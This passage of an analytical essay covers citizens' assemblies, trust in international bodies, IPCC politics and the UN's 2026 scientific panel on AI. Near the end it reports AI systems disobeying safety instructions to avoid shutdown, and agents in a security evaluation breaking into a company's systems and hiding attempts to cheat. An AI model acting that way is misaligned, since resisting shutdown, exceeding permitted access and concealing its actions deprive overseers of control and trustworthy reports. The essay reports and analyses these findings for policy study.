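| World Wide Views, 2009 | About 4,000 in 38 countries | National groups that roughly matched each population | One day |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 | Lottery of places, then local recruitment | 68 hours |
| Global Assembly on Food and Climate, 2026 | 105 from over 60 countries | Lottery of places, then local recruitment | 42 hours |

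Assemblies take time as well as money. Members of the 2021 assembly gave 6,800 hours in total and those of the 2026 assembly about 4,400, not counting the time of hosts, translators and facilitators. A group of 100 people also cannot measure world opinion with any precision. Even in a perfect random sample of that size, a vote of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

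Members of the 2026 assembly agreed on 22 "calls to action", each with at least 85 per cent support. They wanted governments to reserve at least three-quarters of farm subsidies for sustainable practices, and to protect forests while phasing down industrial livestock farming. Support for the position on forests and livestock shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions, according to *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026) by Rich Wilson, an officer of the foundation behind the assembly. Wilson takes the shift as proof that people reach such conclusions by themselves when they have time and evidence, but it might also reflect the choice of speakers or a wish to agree with the group. Separating these explanations would require a second assembly that heard different speakers, or a similar group that heard none.

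Brazil, which hosted the COP30 climate conference, supported the assembly, but the conference ended two months before the members first met. The organisers presented the results in London in June instead. Neither Wilson nor the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* names a government that has changed a policy as a result. Governments would find it much harder to reach 85 per cent agreement on such proposals because they have to answer to farmers and oil companies at home.

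Wilson also points to Ireland, where citizens' assemblies helped break political deadlocks over same-sex marriage and abortion, questions that had little to do with technological risk. The Irish parliament had asked for the advice, had to respond to it, and could put the proposals to a referendum. The global assemblies seem to have lacked these links to a legislature.

### Genome editing

Human genome editing seems a good subject for a global assembly, because a decision to edit embryos in one country might affect families anywhere and most people have not yet taken sides. In 2020 researchers proposed an assembly in which at least 100 citizens would question experts for about a week and then report on whether the world needed common principles. No results from such an assembly have been published yet.

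Some of the national groups have met. In September 2022, a jury in Britain spent four days discussing whether the government should ever consider changing the law to allow human embryos to be edited for serious genetic conditions, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023). Involve, which ran the discussions, described the jury as part of the planned global assembly. The Innovative Genomics Institute notes that all 22 jurors had first-hand experience of genetic conditions. They were closer to the uncertified experts whom Collins and Evans wanted to hear from than to a cross-section of the public. *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report* (Curato, Parry and van Dijk, 2023) found that experts considered the jury's contribution distinct but expected it to have limited impact.

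The way the jurors were chosen matched advice that came later. In *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing*, Dryzek (2025) concludes from recent juries and assemblies that random selection does not by itself produce a representative or fruitful conversation. Dryzek, who wrote the foreword to the evaluation of the 2021 assembly, now recommends recruiting some people with a stake in the subject, deliberately including more people with unusual views, and giving everyone time to learn how to deliberate. This would probably have helped in 2021, when the members' opinions were so similar. It also gives the organisers more power over the outcome, because they have to decide which unusual views to include. The organisers of a 2025 summit on genome editing, in their statement *A Reset for Bioethics*, also call for a wider range of questions and for discussions that do not begin from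 the science and technology.

The name "citizens' assembly" can also be misleading. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, held one on synthetic biology in Bangkok in January 2024. Its participants represented the Union's own members. The list published by IUCN (2024) includes an official from the US State Department and another from Kuwait's environment authority, alongside people from conservation charities. Such a meeting has a much better chance of influencing policy than an assembly of randomly selected strangers, because its participants belong to organisations that will vote on the policy. But it shows very little about what the public would conclude.

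### A test that could settle the matter

None of these exercises had a proper comparison, so they cannot show how much the public added. Regulators could run a better test on a risk they assess many times in similar ways, such as pesticide residues, by assigning applications at random to one of three procedures. In the first, the usual experts would work alone. In the second, the regulators would add experts from other fields, such as bird ecologists or grain inspectors. In the third, they would spend the same extra money on involving growers, workers and ordinary consumers from the start. The second procedure is essential because neither the British trials nor StarLink showed whether adding other experts would have been enough.

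The regulators would also have to decide beforehand what counts as a better assessment. One measure could be how often monitoring over the next five years reveals an important harm or exposure that the assessors had missed. Reviewers could judge this without knowing which procedure the assessors had used. Ministers would promise to answer every recommendation in writing, and researchers would measure influence by checking several years later what happened to each one. The researchers would measure acceptance by surveying people who had not taken part, since the few who did are bound to know more about the process than everyone else.

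Testing whether public participation improves risk assessments would require a large sample. Suppose the usual experts miss something important in 30 per cent of assessments, and public involvement cuts this to 15 per cent. Researchers would need about 120 assessments under each procedure to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, so comparing three procedures would take about 360. The international expert meetings on pesticide residues evaluate roughly 30 chemicals a year, so they would need about twelve years unless national regulators joined in. Governments could not run such an experiment on a technology they approve only once or twice, and would have to extrapolate from the pesticide results.

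## Why legitimacy and trust are scarce above the national level

Even if such experiments made international assessments more accurate, governments and citizens would still have to accept the results. Expertise is plentiful. Haas counts 140 global environmental assessments since 1977 and more than 32 international science panels. Nowotny wrote in 2003 that the "scarce resources" were legitimacy and trust, and Peel drew on this claim in advising governments to start locally with contested risks. An international body can always commission another toxicology study, but it has no comparable way to make people accept a decision they dislike. Nowotny's claim is plausible, though surveys support only part of it.

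### What a ministry can fall back on

Suppose a national ministry and an international body both declare a fungicide safe, and a respected toxicologist then announces that the tests missed nerve damage. At the national level, the minister can answer questions in parliament, and voters can remove the government if they dislike the answers. Growers or shoppers can ask a court to order a new review. Many people will also accept a decision they think is wrong, because they regard the government as theirs and expect to win other arguments later.

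An international body has little legitimacy or trust to draw on. Its officials never stand for election, consumers can rarely take it to court, and few people feel enough loyalty to it to accept a loss for its sake. To justify its decisions, it can point to the treaty that governments signed and to the expertise of its scientists.

Science gives the body the least help when a risk is disputed, which is when the body most needs it. When the science is settled, few people object, and the body hardly needs any other support. If the studies of the fungicide conflict, the body has to defend a judgement, and its own scientists become part of the argument. It then has a motive to present them as more united than they are. Haas lists consensus among experts as a major source of their authority, and warns that a panel that is honest about its disagreements may damage its reputation for knowing the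 answer. British officials faced a similar temptation over BSE, and their reassurances probably lost them more trust in the end than admitting uncertainty early would have.

International bodies differ from national governments only in degree. Many governments do not hold free elections, and some international bodies can rely on more than experts. The European Union has an elected parliament and a powerful court, but average trust in it still fell after the financial crisis, from about 60 per cent in 2007 to about 38 per cent in 2013 (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023, *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance*).

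### Participation, procedure and results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf proposed that the European Union could justify its power either by letting people take part in its decisions or by solving problems for them. Researchers call these input and output legitimacy. Scharpf wanted to know what would give the Union the right to decide. Later researchers used the distinction to study what makes people believe that a body has that right (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019, *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*). Some writers add a third source of legitimacy, the way a body does its work, which includes whether officials treat everyone alike and publish their reasons.

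The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane define legitimacy as "the right to rule". In their 2006 account, an international institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must also respect basic human rights, provide benefits that people could not get without it, and follow its own stated aims and procedures. Outsiders need enough information to check whether it meets these conditions. An institution could meet them all and still be unpopular.

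Haas lists thirteen criteria for scientific panels, and independence from states is only one of them. The "inputs" are mostly qualities the experts already have, such as their reputation, while openness and regional balance count as process.

Some of the criteria conflict. Suppose a panel on pesticides has 20 seats. If the organisers pick the 20 most cited toxicologists, most will probably come from rich countries, and African governments may doubt that the panel understands their farms. If the organisers reserve half the seats for other regions, critics can say they passed over stronger candidates. Publishing the minutes would let everyone see how the panel reached its conclusions and where its members disagreed. Haas thinks careful selection can reconcile competence with geographic balance, but the organisers must still decide whose doubts matter most.

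### Whose belief counts?

It is hard to say who would have to believe in an international body for it to be legitimate, and each rule for counting views could produce a different majority on the same fungicide. If every person's view counts equally, India and China together have more than a third of the votes. If every state counts equally, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same say as India. If only the people exposed to a risk count, somebody first has to decide what the risk is, and that decision may again exclude the fruit pickers who took off their protective suits.

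Opinion polls do not make up for the lack of legitimacy above the national level. Peel notes that public views keep changing and are hard to survey accurately. A randomly selected global assembly might be more balanced, but no electorate would have authorised its members.

International bodies find it easier to hear from campaign groups, which have offices, lawyers and established positions, but it is often unclear whom these groups represent. Peel also warns that new rights to take part may mainly help business organisations and professional groups, which are often better placed to use them.

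In 2025, after governments failed to agree on when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) should publish its next reports, an adviser at Greenpeace East Asia said that "climate vulnerable countries cannot wait", according to Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*. The governments of the least developed countries and of many small islands also wanted the reports early, but the government of Kenya, where people suffer badly from drought, wanted more time. Greenpeace was voicing the opinion of many vulnerable countries, but it had no mandate from any of them and could not speak for all.

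It seems best to treat such groups as sources of evidence rather than as representatives of the public. If a group finds a harm that assessors have missed, it deserves a hearing even if it has only twelve members, because others can check the evidence. But when a group says what "the public" will accept, an international body should ask how it knows.

### What people say they trust

The most extensive evidence on trust in scientists comes from Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. They gave the same online questionnaire to 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. They combined the answers to twelve questions about scientists' competence, integrity, goodwill and openness to other views into a trust score from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.62, and no country had low trust overall.

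People rated scientists highest for competence, at 4.02, and lowest for openness, at 3.33. While 78 per cent thought scientists were qualified to do important research, only 42 per cent thought they paid attention to other people's views. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of open assessment, although the survey cannot show that more openness would raise trust. Only 21 per cent disagreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy, so most people do not seem to share the worry that scientists damage their standing by getting close to politics.

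*How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* reports a gloomier figure: only 18 per cent of the world's population had high trust in scientists in 2018. That figure comes from the Wellcome Global Monitor, in which another 54 per cent had medium trust, so the two surveys are closer than they look. Most people trust scientists moderately, and a writer can make this sound like a crisis or a success by choosing whether to count medium trust as trust.

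Cologna and colleagues also compared trust in scientists with trust in governments across countries and found no clear relationship (correlation 0.14, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). A population that distrusts its government may therefore still trust scientists, which helps an international body that has to rely on them.

The survey has weaknesses. Respondents needed internet access, and in some countries, including India and Ethiopia, the questionnaire was in a language that many people do not speak, so the samples there probably overrepresent educated people. Statistical checks did not establish that people in different countries used the scale in the same way, so small differences between countries mean little. The researchers also asked about scientists in general, and someone who trusts a local doctor may feel differently about an international committee.

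Dellmuth and Tallberg used two long-running surveys of values to study confidence in international organisations. In the most recent round, about 48 per cent of people had quite a lot or a great deal of confidence in the UN, compared with 41 per cent for their own government. Confidence in the UN had fallen from about 58 per cent in 1994 to 46 per cent in 2014 before recovering slightly. Among seven global organisations, the World Health Organization had the highest rating, at about 60 per cent, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the NATO military alliance had 40 per cent or a little less. Dellmuth and Tallberg found fluctuations in particular countries but no consistent long-term decline.

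Opinion of the UN varies widely between countries. Pew Research Center (2026) found that a median of 55 per cent across 37 countries had a favourable view of it and 37 per cent an unfavourable one. In Kenya 72 per cent were favourable, and in Israel 18 per cent. The median favourable share in Pew Research Center (2025) was 61 per cent, but that survey covered 25 countries, so the two figures do not show that support fell. Opinion also varies within countries. In 2025, 77 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans in the United States viewed the UN favourably, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Support Working Through United Nations*.

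Leaders tend to have more confidence in international organisations than other citizens do. Between 2017 and 2019, interviewers questioned 599 people in senior positions in politics, business, research, the media and campaign groups in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. Their average confidence in six international organisations was 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.4 for ordinary citizens. The Philippines was the only country where citizens were more confident than leaders, and the difference there was slight. Diplomats who judge public support by talking to each other will therefore probably overestimate it. But the gap was also 0.4 for national governments, so it is not specific to international organisations.

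On these figures, trust above the national level is uneven but not especially scarce, and the UN scores higher than the average government. The UN has an advantage in this comparison, however, because it does not tax people, close their factories or ban their food. Many people have also given it little thought, and 41 per cent of Indians offered Pew no opinion. *Communication about Authority and Purpose* reports an experiment in Germany and the United States in which people had less confidence in an international organisation when researchers described it as having extensive authority over its member states. This is the best evidence here of scarcity. People may be happy with an international body that advises but much less happy with one that can overrule their government. Nowotny's claim therefore seems to hold better for legitimacy than for trust.

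### What changes their minds

Surveys alone cannot show what causes confidence in an organisation, because people who already like it may assume that it is fair and effective. To address this, Dellmuth and colleagues ran an experiment in late 2016 with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some people read a short statement about the UN or the IMF, for instance that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, while others read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

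The researchers tested six good qualities, three about how the organisation works and three about what it achieves. The table shows how much each raised average confidence compared with people who had read nothing.

| | Democratic | Technocratic | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Procedure** | Open decision-making: 0.43 | Efficient decision-making: 0.46 | Equal say: 0.26 |
| **Results** | Better democracy at home: 0.53 | Solving problems: 0.37 | Equal sharing of benefits: 0.38 |

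All six effects were statistically significant. The largest was similar to the difference between confidence in the UN's work on military conflict and confidence in the IMF, which is a large effect for a single sentence. In a separate analysis of climate policy, however, none of the statements had a significant effect. The groups in that analysis were smaller, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that a remedy for the IMF will work for a climate body.

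People mostly hear about international organisations from others who have opinions about them. *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* reports an experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries. National governments and civil society groups influenced people's views of international organisations more than the organisations themselves did, and criticism had more effect than praise. This puts an international organisation in a worse position than the lack of elections alone would. A minister who dislikes a ruling on fungicides can blame the organisation in Geneva that made it, and voters are more likely to listen to the minister than to the organisation.

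In a worldwide experiment reported in *Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations*, Ghassim (2024) found that organisations' reforms and statements in their own favour did not raise public support by themselves, but generally neutralised attacks by governments and protesters. This may differ from the finding that a sentence about open meetings raises confidence because people have reason to discount an organisation's praise of itself. If so, an international body would be wise to reform before it is in trouble and to let others describe the results.

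### How governments approve climate science

The IPCC has tried harder than any other scientific panel to get governments to agree with its reports. Its 195 member governments agree on the outline of each report and nominate experts to write it. The authors assess published research and revise their chapters after comments from other experts and governments. They also draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line, usually for several days, and must reach consensus on every sentence. The authors attend and can reject a change that contradicts the chapters. Governments accept the much longer chapters as a whole, without editing them.

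This process gives the summaries unusual political weight, because a government that has approved a sentence about rising seas cannot easily dismiss it as foreign propaganda at the next climate conference. According to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body (2026)*, the findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's commitment to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and international courts have cited them.

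Governments can also remove what embarrasses them. In 2014 the American economist Robert Stavins, who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject, cutting whatever made any one government uncomfortable. The chapter itself remained intact and available, but few ministers read the chapters.

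Approval also does little to protect against error. The panel's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. The claim was in a chapter, not the summary, so delegates had never examined it line by line. The panel was slow to respond when critics pointed out the error. In 2010 the UN secretary-general asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, to review the panel's procedures.

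As Haas describes, the review found that the panel's management was not open enough and that its working groups described uncertainty in different ways. It warned that the panel's reputation was at risk. It recommended a conflict-of-interest policy, limited terms for the chair, clearer rules for choosing authors, stronger checks that authors had dealt with reviewers' comments, and an executive committee that included people from outside the panel.

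The panel adopted many of these proposals. It issued common guidance on uncertainty, though authors still applied it inconsistently. In 2011 it set up an executive committee, but filled it with its own office-holders and staff. The reforms made the scientists more accountable for their mistakes, but governments kept control of nominations and of the summaries, and became no more accountable for their edits. Haas concludes that the whole assessment remained subordinate to states' worries about the cost of climate policy.

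### The dispute over dates

The panel's latest crisis is about when to publish. In January 2024 governments agreed in Istanbul to finish the final report of the current cycle by late 2029, according to the Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*. They left open the dates of the three main reports, on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to reduce emissions. Many rich countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three in time for the 2028 review of governments' collective progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several others want the impacts and emissions reports in 2029.

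By October 2026, when governments met in Addis Ababa, they had failed six times in a row to agree on a schedule for the IPCC's climate science reports, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). The meeting ran past its scheduled end, and some delegates from poor countries and small islands had to leave to catch flights. The chair, Jim Skea, then suspended it without agreement on the dates or even the budget. He had told delegates at the start that their decision would matter for the panel's reputation, according to ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026).

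On 4 December, IPCC member governments agreed on a 2027 budget that allows work on all the planned reports to continue. They postponed the decision on the reports' dates until their next in-person meeting, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

Supporters of a later date say a hurried assessment would exclude scientists from poorer countries. These scientists write for the panel without pay, often alongside a full-time job, and may struggle to publish their research before the deadline. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, argues a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries have criticised governments with "entrenched interests" against cutting emissions. Both explanations may be true, since countries can support the same delay for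 different reasons.

The oil exporters' argument about inclusion is harder to accept because the least developed countries, whose scientists have some of the fewest resources, want the reports early. Zambia suggested the panel could meet the 2028 deadline and still protect poorer countries' participation, for instance by not holding several reviews at once. Delegates also discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one. The panel's secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of completing the reports by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*. The proposal failed because governments could not agree on the budget or the dates. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors said in an open letter that they would keep working, and that an assessment published after the decisions it should inform could not serve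 its purpose.

The dispute is about which evidence will be available in 2028, not whether the scientists are competent, and the consensus rule gives every government a say in that. If each of the 195 members were 99 per cent likely to accept a proposed date, and they decided independently, all of them would accept it only about one time in seven. Real governments bargain and follow their allies, so the calculation exaggerates the difficulty, but it shows how much harder it is for a body to reach a decision when every member must consent.

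If the panel let scientists set the timetable, or let governments vote on it, it would publish on time, but the overruled governments might disown the reports. A better compromise would be to keep line-by-line approval of the summaries and fix the publication dates before anyone knows which negotiations they will affect. The Montreal Protocol's regular scientific reviews work in a similar way. Governments would still have to agree to this, and those that benefit from delay have little reason to.

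### Can good results replace participation?

Some writers think this attention to participation and consent is a mistake. In *Expert networking and international governance*, Eriksen describes an extreme position that international bodies should base their legitimacy on technical competence and stop trying to be democratic. Eriksen also describes an intermediate position, that democracy beyond the state can differ from national democracy but people must still be able to challenge experts.

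Haas gives central banks as an example of results making up for procedure, because people may overlook how a bank makes its decisions if they believe it works. The World Health Organization is another possible example. It led the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980, with no global assembly to advise it, and people in the survey had more confidence in it than in the other six organisations. But they may simply like health more than loans or trade. In the experiment in Germany and the United States, an organisation's purpose by itself affected people's confidence, and free trade was less popular than peace and security.

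Central banks' results are also usually easier to judge than those of bodies dealing with risk, because anyone can compare this month's inflation with the target. If an international limit on a fungicide prevents three illnesses a year, nobody knows who would have fallen ill, so the people it protected don't know to credit it. Some results take decades to appear. People may also disagree about what a good result is. With GM crops, for example, a safe harvest is a success to a farmer but irrelevant to a neighbour who never wanted the crop.

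The experiments suggest that procedure and results both matter, but they measured confidence, which people can express without giving anything up. A more decisive experiment would ask people to accept a loss. Researchers could tell shoppers that a pesticide ban will raise the price of apples by 10 per cent, then invite them to sign a real petition against it. They could randomly vary whether a national ministry or an international body imposed the ban, whether growers and consumers took part in the decision, and whether the institution's earlier decisions had prevented illness.

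If, all else equal, more people signed when the ban came from the international body, legitimacy would be scarce above the national level in the sense that matters for risk decisions. If a good record closed the gap without public participation, the defenders of technical competence would be right, at least for apples. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a contested technology, because a record of preventing food poisoning may not persuade anyone about GM crops.

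## Who assesses the risks of advanced AI for the world

People disagree about advanced AI at least as much as they did about GM crops, and no international body has had time to build a record of judging its risks. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the first global scientific panel on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gave the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity.

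The panel must publish one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, based on existing research, and can add shorter briefs on particular topics. Its remit excludes military uses. It can give governments information relevant to their decisions, but it cannot recommend what to decide or make rules. The same resolution created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which also cannot make rules. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss the panel's report there.

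Anyone could apply for a seat, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and none could work for the UN. In March the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

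### Independence from whom?

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he describes the argument over the panel's independence. The bloc wanted a limited channel for governments to guide how the panel is run, and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel that might give governments influence over the panel.

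The richer countries got most of what they wanted. The Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, but no committee of governments supervises the panel or approves its text. The richer countries had a good argument, since governments can delete embarrassing sentences from the IPCC's summaries. The developing countries were also reasonably worried, because a government with few AI experts of its own has hardly any other way to get its questions onto the agenda.

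Governments cannot change the text of the panel's reports, but they kept one way to change the panel itself. The General Assembly, where they vote, can reconsider the mandates of both the panel and the Dialogue in 2027.

Nearly everyone in the negotiations agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States, and Oweke questions whether the panel can avoid their influence. These members' knowledge of how companies build and test AI is useful, but their employers probably forbid them to share confidential results. The panel may therefore have accepted a conflict of interest without gaining that information. Four members also have more influence in a group that works by consensus than in one that votes. This weakness in the design does not show that any of the four has blocked a finding.

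Governments also wanted to limit the role of the UN's own staff. According to Oweke, they were unwilling to make the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies the secretariat and preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies. But the United Nations lists that office as the secretariat's coordinator, with staff from two other agencies. It says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the findings need no UN approval.

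The resolution does not explain how the panel should vote, review drafts or record dissent. Oweke attributes the gap to governments' failure to agree on detailed principles. The panel does not seem to have published rules of procedure since. The best public guide to its methods is a disclaimer in its first report. It states that members had full discretion over the content and broadly agree with the findings, though none has to endorse every point.

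A week after that report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report left open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The objection is fair because, even if the members are independent, outsiders have to take this on trust unless the panel publishes its procedures, and having to rely on trust would not satisfy Buchanan and Keohane's test of legitimacy.

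### The first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, after about six weeks of writing. Ressa summed up the report by saying that progress is not slowing, power is concentrating, and human control is not guaranteed.

The report cites Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI. The best AI score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On the concentration of AI development, the report says that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable new models in 2025.

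Third, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some AI systems disobeyed safety instructions so that they would not be shut down. The report also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

The panel presented these findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the European Union called for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and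 economic growth.

The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first. Most other groups put safety first. The panel's report covers both at length. When Tanner and colleagues brought specialists together later in July, some said the report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety as well as capacity-building. Others thought the Geneva discussion had stayed abstract.

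In the summary they published in September, the Dialogue's co-chairs noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither CADE nor Tanner and colleagues name a government that changed its policy because of the report, though a few months is little time for such a change.

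Some critics disliked the report's framing. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) singles out as sensible the report's statement that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment. Other passages are easier to read as though the technology acted alone, such as the heading "Artificial intelligence can erode the shared reality". The same evidence can be described as chatbots flattering vulnerable users or as companies training chatbots to please. The first description may lead a minister to look for a technical repair, and the second may lead them to look at the companies' incentives.

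### A clean separation?

At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse new models before their release. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. He said that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth. The panel would therefore describe the facts, and governments would use the Dialogue to discuss what they wanted to do.

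This is almost exactly Haas's case for separation, but the panel did not fully follow it. Its report says that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which most people would call a recommendation. Ressa told reporters that the report's strongest directional claim was about regulating the systems behind online persuasion instead of policing individual posts. That may be good advice, but it depends on how one weighs free speech against manipulation, as well as on evidence about what works.

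These lapses are small, and a report about risks would be almost useless if no sentence in it implied a policy. But the lapses give an opponent of AI regulation an excuse to call the whole report political. It would have been safer to write that companies currently profit from making chatbots flattering, and to let governments draw the conclusion.

### What forty people can agree on

Ressa said the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). At the launch she called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and said the panel's concerns went further.

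The panel's findings are credible because its members must accept them jointly. The members include citizens of the United States, China, Russia and Iran, so governments cannot easily dismiss the findings as one country's propaganda. The rule also limits the influence of the most alarmed and most relaxed members, which matters because the panel is new and could lose its reputation with one bad prediction.

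Consensus wording hides the most information when experts disagree about a risk. Suppose ministers ask a panel of 40 experts how likely it is that people will lose control of an AI system within ten years, with catastrophic results. Half the members say 1 in 1,000 and the other half say 1 in 5. All of them can sign a sentence saying that this "may" happen. A minister who reads it cannot tell whether the experts put the risk at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5, although the second would justify far more drastic measures.

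The panel warns in its executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without estimating how likely they are or saying how far its members disagree. The consensus rule therefore allowed the most contested risk into the report but kept out the information about the disagreement that a minister would need to act on that risk.

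Ressa's image of a floor is also slightly misleading, because a consensus rule excludes reassuring claims as well as alarming ones. Bengio told reporters that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence for it. If half the panel had been convinced that the danger was tiny, the panel could not have reported that as a finding either. Readers therefore cannot assume that the claims the panel left out were more alarming than its findings.

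The panel's mandate does not require it to report only what all its members agree on. Its report describes the task as documenting disagreements as well as consensus. Under the Codex principles, food-safety experts should likewise report minority opinions. The panel could ask each member for an anonymous estimate of a contested risk, then publish the range and the main reasons on each side.

Estimates of an unprecedented event are uncertain, however precise they look. Governments would quote whichever extreme suited them, and the average would depend on which experts the Secretary-General had picked. I still think ministers would be better off with the range. In the example, they would learn that the experts differ by a factor of 200, and could ask what evidence would narrow the gap between the two groups.

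### The September brief

The panel's first thematic brief partly did this. During a security evaluation over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and hid attempts to cheat in the evaluation.

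*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, released by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 21 September 2026, separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

It also set out two possible explanations for the incident, which is much more useful to a minister than a warning that something may go wrong. The first is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are advancing more slowly than capabilities. The second, more serious explanation is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better security would help a great deal if the problem is mainly the first. If it is the second, companies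 may have to change how they train AI, and safeguards may fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

But the panel did this in a brief, which Oweke notes receives less scientific scrutiny than an annual report. It released the brief as an advance unedited version because world leaders were meeting in New York that week. The panel therefore assessed the most disputed risk the most quickly. This is defensible, since a careful assessment a year later might have come too late to be useful. However, an error would do more damage, as the IPCC learned from one wrong sentence about Himalayan glaciers.

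Members also struggled to find the right tone. At an event that day, several of them warned against apocalyptic language, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. One of them, Google DeepMind executive Joëlle Barral, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio asked people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. In its own press release, however, the panel said that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling".

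### Two other groups of experts

Before the UN panel existed, governments asked for an international review of AI safety at a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England. Over 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). According to the report, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated one representative to an advisory panel. Governments could comment through their nominees but could not veto any of the content, because the experts, chaired by Bengio, had full discretion over it.

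An earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report was more open about disagreement than the UN panel's summary. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought the likelihood modest but the harm severe enough to deserve attention, according to a passage quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. A minister reading that passage learns that experts hold all three views, but not how many hold each.

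Specialists at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe saw the UN panel's report and the safety report converging on similar risks. However, Bengio leads one group and co-leads the other, and Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, also worked on both. The two groups also read many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent results would be.

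The European Union has a scientific panel with a more practical job. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set it up under the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. The European Commission selects the experts through an open call, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted implementing regulation on establishment of a scientific panel*. The Act requires them to be independent of any company that provides AI. The four technology employees on the UN panel would be unlikely to meet this condition.

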